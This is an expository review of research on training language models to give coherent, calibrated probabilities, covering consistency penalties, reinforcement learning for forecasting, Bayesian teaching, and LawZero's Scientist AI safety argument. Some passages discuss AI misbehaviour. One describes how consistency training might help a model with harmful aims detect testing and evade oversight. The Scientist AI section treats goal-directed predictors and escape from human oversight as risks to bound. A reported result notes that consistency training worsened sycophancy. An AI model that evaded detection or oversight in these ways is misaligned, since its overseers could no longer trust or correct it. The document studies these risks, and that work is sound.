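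The table shows the results for the second experiment, with ten runs in each main group and a weight of λ = 0.3. The third column comes from a later experiment that used the anchor without the penalty.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

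The anchor alone more than halved the incoherence on negations, because it scores a statement against t and its negation against 1 − t, which add up to 1. It did not reduce contradictions between formats, so the reduction there came from the penalty.

Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 percent with the anchor and penalty, compared with 83.2 percent for the control group. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so coherence did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the result does not show that it improved accuracy. One of the ten runs clearly deteriorated, and another narrowly missed the accuracy Dragonevskiy had required.

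It is less clear that the anchor prevented the collapse, because Dragonevskiy had also lowered λ and begun saving the best version of the model from each run. Four runs with the anchor and the original λ of 1 did well, so lowering λ was not essential. But he did not test the penalty without the anchor while saving the best version.

Coherence improved more broadly than he had predicted. The penalty covered only pairs of statements, but in all ten runs the model also became more coherent on sets of three related by transitivity. Average incoherence on these sets fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, whereas it rose to 0.020 in the control group, which was trained on facts alone.

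### Cheaper repairs and harder conditions

A linear program can make answers coherent without training by replacing them with the closest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model. It raised accuracy on pairs of negations from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, but lowered accuracy on statements with two wordings from 50.0 to 46.8 percent. Training gave far better accuracy on facts, but the comparison is unfair because the trained model had learned from labelled facts and the linear program had none.

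Ordinary text doesn't specify how statements are related, so Dragonevskiy trained a second, small network to find profitable bets. The network divided its stake among four groups of related statements and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. It received the prices and superficial features, such as shared words and signs of negation, but no labels identifying the decoys. The share of its stake on the genuine groups rose from about 50 to 75 percent. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as before and kept its accuracy on facts. However, its average accuracy on questions that combined comparisons was only 73.5 percent, compared with 94 percent for the earlier control group.

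The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model. Incoherence on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and profits between formats fell by about half, but one of four runs dropped to 51.3 percent accuracy on facts. Halving λ or strengthening the anchor prevented this in a follow-up, though with only two runs for each setting. The main results also held for Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, where the penalty halved the profit between formats. That model was still much more coherent than its control on a wording of negation not used in training, though less so than on the training wording.

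Overconfidence complicates the measurements, because a model that gives nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1 can also have zero incoherence. Dragonevskiy measured informativeness as 1 − H(p) / H(0.5), where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no forecast with probability p. This is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on fictional statements, about which it had no information. He concludes that overconfidence explains some of the apparent improvement in coherence with model size. SmolLM3, from another developer, did not show this pattern and was more confident about real facts than about fictional ones.

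He reports informativeness only for the untrained models. His accuracy figures depend on which answer the trained models ranked highest, not on whether their probabilities were well calibrated, so the experiments don't show that the penalty brings probabilities closer to the right values. The experiments are also the work of one author and use small models and statements generated from templates.

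### Matching early answers to later ones

*From Drift to Coherence* describes a penalty for breaking the martingale property. The model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and sees its previous answers each time. Suppose it first gives option A a probability of 0.5, but its sixth answer gives A an average probability of 0.7 across many simulated sequences. The model has received no new evidence, so the average should still be 0.5.

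Let pₖ be the model's average prediction for the answer k steps ahead. The loss is

L = average over k₁ < k₂ of H(pₖ₂, pₖ₁),

where H is the cross-entropy, the average log score of the earlier prediction if the answers follow the later one. Training treats the later prediction as fixed and moves the earlier one towards it, here from 0.5 towards 0.7. The reason for choosing this direction is that the predictions of untrained models drift at first but usually settle after about five answers. A settled prediction need not be closer to the truth.

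The paper proves that the remaining drift is at most C√ε, for a constant C, under three conditions:

- The simulated averages become accurate as the number of simulations grows.
- After training, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions at any two horizons is at most ε, whatever answers came before.
- Training includes every pair of horizons with some probability.

The second condition assumes that training has largely succeeded, so the theorem shows that a small loss implies a small drift, but not that training will achieve a small loss. The third condition isn't fully met, because the training loss only covered predictions up to six answers ahead.

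The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on questions from one test of common sense. Drift fell sharply on that test and on two others. To stabilise the model further, they put a few of its own ordinary answers, which they call seed answers, in the prompt. The table gives Llama's Brier scores, which here add up the squared errors for all the options and can reach 2.

| Llama 3.1 8B | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
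|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.563 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Untrained, repeated answers, five seeds | 0.509 | 0.328 | 0.432 |
| Trained, five seeds | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.330 |

With five seeds, the trained model had better scores than asking the question directly on all three tests, and almost the same accuracy. It did better than the untrained model with seeds on two tests and slightly worse on the third. With one seed, the trained model scored 0.357 on AI2-ARC, worse than asking directly. The researchers conclude that reducing drift does not reliably improve calibration, because the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

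### Objections to training for consistency

Pres and colleagues support their position with eight case studies instead of new experiments. Some recast existing methods as forms of consistency training, and others propose new uses, such as training a model to predict which prompts would make it break its own rules. One case, particularly relevant to forecasting, is training a model to state how likely it is to answer a question correctly, using a proper scoring rule to compare its stated probability with its actual success rate. Pres and colleagues point out that this requires an outside source of truth, because the model cannot work out for itself which of its answers are correct.

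One of the objections they answer is that someone still has to specify which answers belong together, which may be as hard as specifying the right behaviour. They reply that recognising a contradiction is usually easier than writing a consistent answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. This reply is strongest for negations and paraphrases, and weaker for statements whose relation depends on a difficult proof.

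They also concede that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent this, they propose keeping ordinary training objectives in the loss or stopping the model from moving far from its original behaviour. An ordinary objective may not be enough, since half the runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment collapsed even with a log score on facts in the loss. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour also preserves its errors. Pres and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Africa and Mani, in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

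Another objection is that strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including what it tends to do and when people are testing it. This could help a model with harmful aims avoid detection. Pres and colleagues think this risk calls for careful testing but doesn't justify abandoning the approach, and they expect models that describe their own behaviour consistently to be easier to oversee. The concern applies more directly to training a model to describe itself than to comparing its probabilities for rain and no rain.

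Nobody can supply the truth of latent statements, so an anchor that scores known facts can influence answers about latent statements only through the parameters that both kinds of answer share. A network that can tell the two kinds of statement apart could be accurate about known facts but coherent and wrong about latent statements. In the storm example, the fixed prior and likelihoods ruled out the wrong answer, but a coherence penalty with an anchor on other facts has no such constraint.

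Canavan and colleagues tested how far easy facts can help with harder questions. They trained a probe on simple labelled comparisons of numbers, then used it to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and 67 percent with the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also combined the loss from contrast-consistent search with a supervised loss on the easy comparisons, similar to Dragonevskiy's combination of penalty and anchor. The combined probes sometimes did better than either method alone, but they still tracked political leaning when the question was about factual accuracy.

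## Training experiments: coherence gained from outcomes or Bayesian examples

Training better forecasters may make a coherence penalty unnecessary, because the theorem of Predd and colleagues implies that the best possible forecasts under a continuous proper scoring rule are coherent.

This argument describes the end point of training, but a model can become less coherent before reaching it. Suppose the right probability of rain is 0.5 and a model gives 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. If training lowers the first answer to 0.6 and leaves the second alone, the forecasts become more accurate but no longer add up to 1.

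A proper score also gives only a weak incentive to remove small contradictions. Making the rain forecast of 0.6 and 0.5 coherent lowers its total Brier score by 0.005, which is hard to detect when the total is 0.41 on a wet day and 0.61 on a dry one.

In the control runs of Dragonevskiy's first experiment, training on facts alone raised accuracy on new facts from 55 to 86 percent, but it also raised median incoherence on negations from 0.237 to 0.331. When he repeated the experiment with a larger model, he kept the version from each run that did best on accuracy and coherence together, which was the untrained model in two of the four control runs.

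### Reinforcement learning on news events

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to forecast events and measured its coherence before and after training. The reward did not compare the model's answers across related questions, so any change in coherence was a side effect.

The training questions came mainly from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, and another discarded those that were ambiguous or that the article did not answer. Over 40 percent of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any that still contained the answer. About 52,000 questions remained. Most ask for a name or a place, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right even with bad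 reasoning. The training data also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

The model reasons in writing, gives its best guess, and states the probability q that the guess is right. It does this eight times for each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. This method is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The reward for the open-ended questions is

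1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right

−q² if the guess is wrong.

The first 1 is a bonus for accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If a guess has probability p of being right, the expected value of the Brier part is 2pq − q², which peaks at p² when q = p. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.01 on average, barely more than giving up. A model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of its responses. The bonus raises the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and a model trained with it answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time.

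After training, the model had a better Brier score than the far larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions. Chandak and colleagues then applied the ten consistency rules from Paleka and colleagues to yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028.

| Rule | Guaranteed profit, before → after | Change | Change in the measure that allows for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 → 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
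| Consequence | 0.010 → 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 → 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| But | 0.040 → 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| And-or | 0.033 → 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 → 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Conditional | 0.039 → 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Or | 0.022 → 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 → 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Negation | 0.043 → 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Average | 0.031 → 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

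The paper's main text reports overall reductions of 44 and 19 percent, but the reductions calculated from the scores in its table are 15 and 4 percent. The table compares one trained model with the original and has no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise.

The percentages make the gains look more uneven than they were. The "and" and consequence rules started with the smallest violations, and the profit on the "but" rule fell slightly more in absolute terms than the profit on the "and" rule. The "and" and consequence rules are also easier to satisfy, because they only require a probability to stay within limits, while most of the others require an exact equality.

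The worse result on negations is more surprising, since this is the simplest rule. For answers near 0.5, a profit of 0.043 means that the two probabilities add up to about 0.21 more or less than 1, and a profit of 0.063 means a gap of about 0.25. Chandak and colleagues do not explain the change, but the training data suggest a possible cause. Over 96 percent of the questions asked for the probability of the model's own best guess, which was usually wrong, so the model learned to report low numbers. If it also did this on yes-or-no questions, it would give low probabilities to both an event and its negation. Most of the other rules would not expose this problem, since a forecaster that gave every statement a probability of zero would satisfy all of them except negation. The published scores do not show whether the sums were too high or too low, so they cannot confirm this explanation, which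 also does not account for the mixed result on the "or" rule.

### Noise and overconfidence

Outcomes are noisy labels. If a fair die lands on six, a forecast of 1 for six scores better than the correct forecast of 1/6. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage and replaced it with 100 with that probability, and with 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, a small model trained on these random labels solved about 65 percent of the problems, compared with 75 percent for one trained on the real answers. At this scale, training on the random labels was even worse than rewarding a model only for the format of its answers, which gave about 67.5 percent.

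When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they came to predict 50 percent for every question. These forecasts pass every negation check but give no information about which events are more likely. He had more success using prices from the prediction market Polymarket as labels, since a price of 17 cents is much closer to a probability than an outcome of 0 or 1. In a note added in October 2026, he says that a flaw in the standard version of GRPO weakens his results from training on outcomes.

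*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified that flaw. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and a model's three responses are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows how strongly training reinforces each response on average when the reward is the log score.

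| Response | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

The division makes training favour 0.8 instead of the correct answer. The three log scores are further apart when the event does not happen, so GRPO divides by a larger number in that case. This gives the penalty for overconfidence too little weight compared with the reward for high answers when the event happens. The distortion grows as the model's answers rise.

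Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards on simulated events with known probabilities. Standard GRPO, which includes the division, drove every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest the model could give. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its average calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Chandak and colleagues had left the division out.

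This kind of overconfidence can be hard to detect with consistency checks. It would turn forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain into 0.99 and 0.01, which still add up to 1. But it would turn chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three candidates into 0.01 each, which add up to only 0.03.

Two papers report overconfidence after GRPO on tasks whose answers don't depend on chance. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO were 3 percent more accurate on average than models trained directly on the correct answers, but most of their confidence levels stayed close to 1. Direct training reduced the calibration error to about 7 percent on one test and 4 percent on another. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), GRPO made a model more confident even in its wrong answers. The paper attributes this partly to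 clipping, which limits the size of each update. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping did no harm when the reward was a proper score for a stated probability, so the cause may differ between the two settings.

### Imitating an exact Bayesian

Developers can avoid the noise in outcomes if they can calculate what a Bayesian would predict. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task simple enough for this. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed preference about each feature, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones.

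Excluding the user with no preferences leaves 624 possible users. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with equal probabilities for all of them, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends the flight that looks best under the current probabilities. Qiu and colleagues trained three language models to imitate its recommendations and, for comparison, trained others on the flights the users wanted. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight.

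| Model | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian Assistant itself | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, especially in the early rounds, yet its answers were better training data than the correct ones. This is probably because a user's first choice depends on preferences the model has no evidence about yet, so training on that choice rewards lucky guesses. The Bayesian Assistant bases its recommendations only on evidence that is also available to the model.

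The skill transferred to new tasks. Without further training, the Gemma model taught by the Bayesian Assistant chose the right hotel 66 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the one trained on correct answers and 37 percent for the untrained model. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73, 61 and 54 percent. The shopping result is more useful because nobody has written an exact Bayesian model for that task. With 500 human participants as users, training on the Bayesian Assistant still worked better than training on correct answers, but the untrained models also did well from the start because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights.

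These tests score recommendations, and a model could choose the right flight while holding incoherent probabilities. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, therefore trained simple probes to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the same Gemma models' internal activations. The beliefs in the model taught by the Bayesian Assistant were closer to the correct posterior, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.35 compared with 0.45 for the model trained on correct answers. Neither model had received the users' preferences as labels, so both had learned something about these latent preferences from recommendations alone.

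The model taught by the Bayesian Assistant also made better use of its beliefs than the other model did. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied those beliefs into the other model, its recommendations became more Bayesian, but still less so than the first model's. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, and changing it made no significant difference to either model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. However, both models put more probability on their preferred flight than the Bayesian Assistant did.

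### Rewarding consistency directly

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose training a forecaster on outcomes and also rewarding its answers to related questions, which a language model would write, some of them with hindsight. They worry that a forecaster can raise its reward on the training questions by moving its probabilities towards 0 or 1, whether or not its reasoning supports this. A model that reasons well about an election should also make sensible forecasts about related events, such as who will lead the polls in October.

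This is looser than a coherence penalty, because each additional question still needs an outcome. Another of their proposals, closer to the martingale property, is to train a December forecast towards the market's February forecast or the model's own, since today's probability should equal the average of later ones. Unlike the repeated answers in *From Drift to Coherence*, the February forecast reflects real news, and it is available even for questions that have not been resolved.

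Lee and colleagues compared the possible labels in simulations but did not train a forecaster. The nearest test of a consistency reward is Dragonevskiy's penalty, which he applied to facts and fictional statements rather than forecasts. Some evidence comes from forecasting without training. Lee and colleagues report that the winner of a Metaculus competition for AI systems improved its forecasts by asking about alternatives together, such as whether an economy would first shrink in the summer, autumn or winter.

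### Choosing between the signals

| Training signal | What it needs | What it has improved | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | Resolved questions, in large numbers | Accuracy, calibration and most consistency checks | Contradictions between an event and its negation |
| A Bayesian model's answers | A prior and likelihoods that someone can write down | Learning from evidence, including on new tasks | Any errors in the Bayesian model |
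| Consistency rewards | Questions with known relations | Coherence on facts, with forecasts untested | The choice between coherent answers |

Consistency rewards could make up for some of the weaknesses of outcome rewards. A penalty for contradictions adds no noise from luck and can be computed before the result is known, while outcome rewards favour accurate answers over merely coherent ones. Andrews also recommends using coherence penalties alongside other training signals, and Chandak and colleagues found worse results on negation, which is a reason to try the combination.

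None of the three training signals is enough for latent statements in ordinary language. Many of these statements have no observed outcome, nobody can write down the likelihoods an exact Bayesian teacher would need, and consistency alone does not identify the right answer. When a forecast can influence the event, rewarding it based on the outcome also favours self-fulfilling forecasts. The Scientist AI proposal therefore rules out rewarding a prediction for its effects.

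## Safety argument: a predictor trained towards the posterior without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI to estimate the probabilities of latent statements. For example, if newspapers disagree about whether a mayor took a bribe, it would estimate the probability that the mayor did. Bengio and colleagues argue that suitable training would bring its Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior, and that this training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that pursues goals of its own.

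Bengio and colleagues think current language models can acquire such goals first when they learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then when developers reward them for answers that people approve of. They call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

### From a newspaper story to a probability

Suppose a newspaper, the Courier, prints "The mayor took a bribe." An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI's data would instead contain the statement "The Courier claimed on 3 May that the mayor took a bribe", which is true even if the mayor is innocent.

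Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. They use plain statements, such as "the mayor took a bribe", only for direct measurements, the output of computations, and proven results. Everything else enters the data as a record of who said what, where and when. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it, but a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who write it.

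Contextualization produces a collection of true statements that can serve as evidence in Bayes' rule. The plain statement "the mayor took a bribe" becomes latent, because its truth remains unknown. A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include that claim as a latent statement. It may also add others, such as "the Courier's owner is campaigning against the mayor".

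The table works through this example with invented numbers.

| Mayor took a bribe | Owner is campaigning | Prior | Chance the Courier prints the story | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1875 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0625 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The probability that the mayor took a bribe rises from 0.2 to 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375.

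The Predictor can answer the question directly or average over the Explainer's latent statements. Given the story, the probability that the owner is campaigning is 0.75. The probability of a bribe is 1/3 if he is campaigning and 3/4 if he is not, so the average is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3/4 = 0.4375. Real questions involve too many combinations of latent statements to list, so the system would sample a few and average the results.

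Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will be central to the best explanations, because one fact can explain many records. A bribe could explain the Courier's story, a contractor's confession and an otherwise unexplained bank deposit. A predictor that only modelled what people say would need a separate explanation for each.

### What the loss must do

Suppose the Predictor answers 0.7 when asked directly about the bribe, while its answers about the owner still imply 0.4375. These answers break the law of total probability, as did those of several models in Potash's tests. Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing such inconsistencies, citing Richardson's work on probabilistic dependency graphs. They also expect the loss to penalise explanations that sound plausible but do not support their conclusions, because the probabilities of the reasons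 and the conclusion will be inconsistent.

But a wrong answer can be consistent with its explanation. The Predictor could keep its answer of 0.7 and lower the probability that the owner is campaigning from 0.75 to 0.12. The average is then 0.12 × 1/3 + 0.88 × 3/4 = 0.7, so the explanation supports the answer even though both are wrong. As with the storm and the barometer, only a comparison with the prior and likelihoods would reveal the mistake.

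Bengio and colleagues therefore require more than coherence. If Q stands for the Predictor's answers and Pₙ for the posterior after n records, the loss J must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ.

The loss is then positive for every incoherent predictor and for every coherent one with the wrong probabilities.

They state this requirement but do not construct a loss that meets it, and they report no training experiments. A weighted sum of squared differences between Q and Pₙ would have the right minimum, but computing it requires knowing the posterior. The self-consistency and trajectory-balance losses avoid this problem only when the prior and likelihoods are fixed, but Scientist AI would have to learn the likelihoods for newspaper stories.

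### Epistemic caution

Any real training run will stop short of the minimum. Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident errors, so they define a property called epistemic caution. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 0.96 is a failure if the posterior is 0.85 but not if it is 0.92. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

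The proof that Scientist AI would have this property assumes that the Predictor's errors shrink towards zero on almost all questions. Every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, so the failures disappear as well. "Almost all" refers to the questions people typically ask after deployment, so the Predictor could still be confidently wrong on rare questions, including ones that an attacker has searched for.

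Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people could trust the system's confident answers, although it might fail to reveal something it could have worked out. For uncertain events, he would ask about the probability itself. The statement "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95" is either true or false given the data and the prior, so enough computation could settle it even though nobody knows whether the harm will occur. A trustworthy answer in this sense is close to the posterior, but the posterior can be wrong about the world if the data are sparse or misleading.

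### Withholding dangerous answers

An accurate answer can still cause harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55 percent. Before the system releases this answer, a separate program called the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer carries a 30 percent chance of harm, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

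This check, called the guardrail, measures the increase in the log-odds of harm and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Log-odds make the check sensitive to rare disasters, because they rise by about 0.7 both when the probability goes from one in a million to two in a million and when it goes from 1 to 2 percent. If telling a user the probability of the bribe would raise the chance of an attack on the mayor from 0.1 to 0.105 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.05, and with a threshold of 0.1 the user would get the answer.

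The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account. Bengio and colleagues want all decisions that depend on consequences to follow explicit rules that people can inspect, and want to keep consequences out of the Predictor's training signals.

### Consequence invariance

Under consequence invariance, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning based on those effects, as well as choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they performed after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as its training does not favour one effect over another.

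Scoring forecasts against past events can satisfy this requirement. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for predicting events in old news articles, its answers could not change what had happened. A developer who released the model and then rewarded it for the accuracy of its live forecasts would break the requirement, because the forecasts could influence the events. Bengio and colleagues do allow a new training run to include later events in its data as ordinary records.

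Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By their definition, a classifier trained with the log score is not goal-directed, but a classifier trained with double weight on one class is.

The formal version of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after deployment, will decide which of two firms wins a city contract. Swapping heads and tails in every possible future, while leaving the past unchanged, doesn't affect the prior, because both results were equally likely. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how it treats predictors. A loss that favoured predictors for helping the first firm would not be consequence-invariant, because after the swap it would favour those that helped the second. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, since these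 swaps change neither the prior nor the data.

The protection depends on which symmetries exist. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, but it can steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They do not analyse how many symmetries exist among events that people can describe in words, and they acknowledge that the property is hard to test from a system's answers.

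They suggest splitting the loss into two parts. One would train the Predictor's answers about the data and their causes, and the other would train its answers about the future to follow from these without being able to change them. This would satisfy the informal requirement, but they have not shown that it satisfies the formal definition.

### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches the posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that neither a randomly initialised network nor the posterior has coherent goals, so the difficulty is to prevent goals from appearing during training.

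Bengio and colleagues have the designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event, relative to a system that never answers, by more than a set limit. The definition uses the posterior's probabilities, so a hazard that is not evident from the data may not count.

They then sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

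probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the bound works.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Multiplied by | Dangerous share after training | Training runs in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 10% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30% |
| Low | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 60% |

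The chance of a dangerous predictor, averaged over the bands, is about 1 in 11 million. The bound is higher, at 1 in a million, because it combines the largest share, from the middle band, with the largest factor, from the low band.

The proof only averages over the bands, so the result is useful only if C and R are small enough. If C were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

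They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, each through 100 critical messages. To cause this harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

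This figure assumes that the misjudgements are independent, which the theorem does not require, but a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. If one predictor in ten thousand treated any friendly message as harmless, and that error caused all 10,000 misjudgements, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in ten thousand.

The rarity of dangerous predictors also gives little protection if training searches for them. Bengio estimates that a random player would find a winning sequence of about 100 moves in Go with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, yet programs learn to win because training rewards winning. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on C. Without rewards for consequences, training has no direct signal towards dangerous predictors, but it could still favour them by accident if the features that make them dangerous also make them easier for training to reach.

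An appendix to the paper divides the bound for each band into four parts:

dangerous share ≤ exp(K + M + log N − S).

S measures how rare coordinated mistakes are in the band, and N is the number of harmful patterns they could form. M measures how much the random starting networks favour such patterns, and K measures how well the features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to identify dangerous predictors. If S were 100 and the other terms added up to 20, the bound would be e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. If K then increased by 80, the bound would rise to 1.

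Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment to estimate K. Researchers would choose a stand-in for danger, compare predictors with similar losses, and check whether gradients or other training features identify the "dangerous" ones. Finding many such predictors in a band would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

The table separates what they prove from what they assume.

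| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| Confident errors become rare | Proved if the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior |
| C × R limits the chance of a dangerous predictor | Proved if C limits how much training increases the dangerous share |
| A usable loss has the posterior as its only minimum | Required, but not constructed |
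| Latent statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| C and R are small | Argued informally, not measured |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last assumption is needed because many answers that are each acceptable could together create a large risk. If twenty answers each raised the log-odds of a rare harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the harm would be about 2.7 times as likely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

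### Coherent beliefs and coherent preferences

Whether training a system to be coherent risks turning it into an agent with goals depends on whether the training targets beliefs or preferences. Andrews proposes separate penalties for incoherent beliefs, incoherent preferences, and choices that no combination of beliefs and preferences could explain.

The penalty for beliefs is the arbitrage profit calculated from a model's stated probabilities, and the penalty for preferences is calculated from its purchases. Suppose a model spends 10 a week on apples and pears. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week, it could have bought the other week's basket for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, no utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each basket) can explain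 both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore baskets costing 80 percent of the budget or more, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The joint penalty is based on bets. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on tickets that pay out if it rains and tickets that pay out if it stays dry. When each ticket costs 1, it buys 6 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. If the model is risk-averse, this implies that it assigns rain at least as high a probability as dry weather. Later it has 40 to spend, and dry tickets cost 2 while rain tickets still cost 1. It buys 10 rain tickets and 15 dry ones, which implies that it assigns dry weather at least twice the probability of rain. A utility function could explain both purchases if the tickets were ordinary goods, but no single probability of rain can. In each purchase, the smaller number of tickets is two thirds of the larger, which gives a penalty of 1/3.

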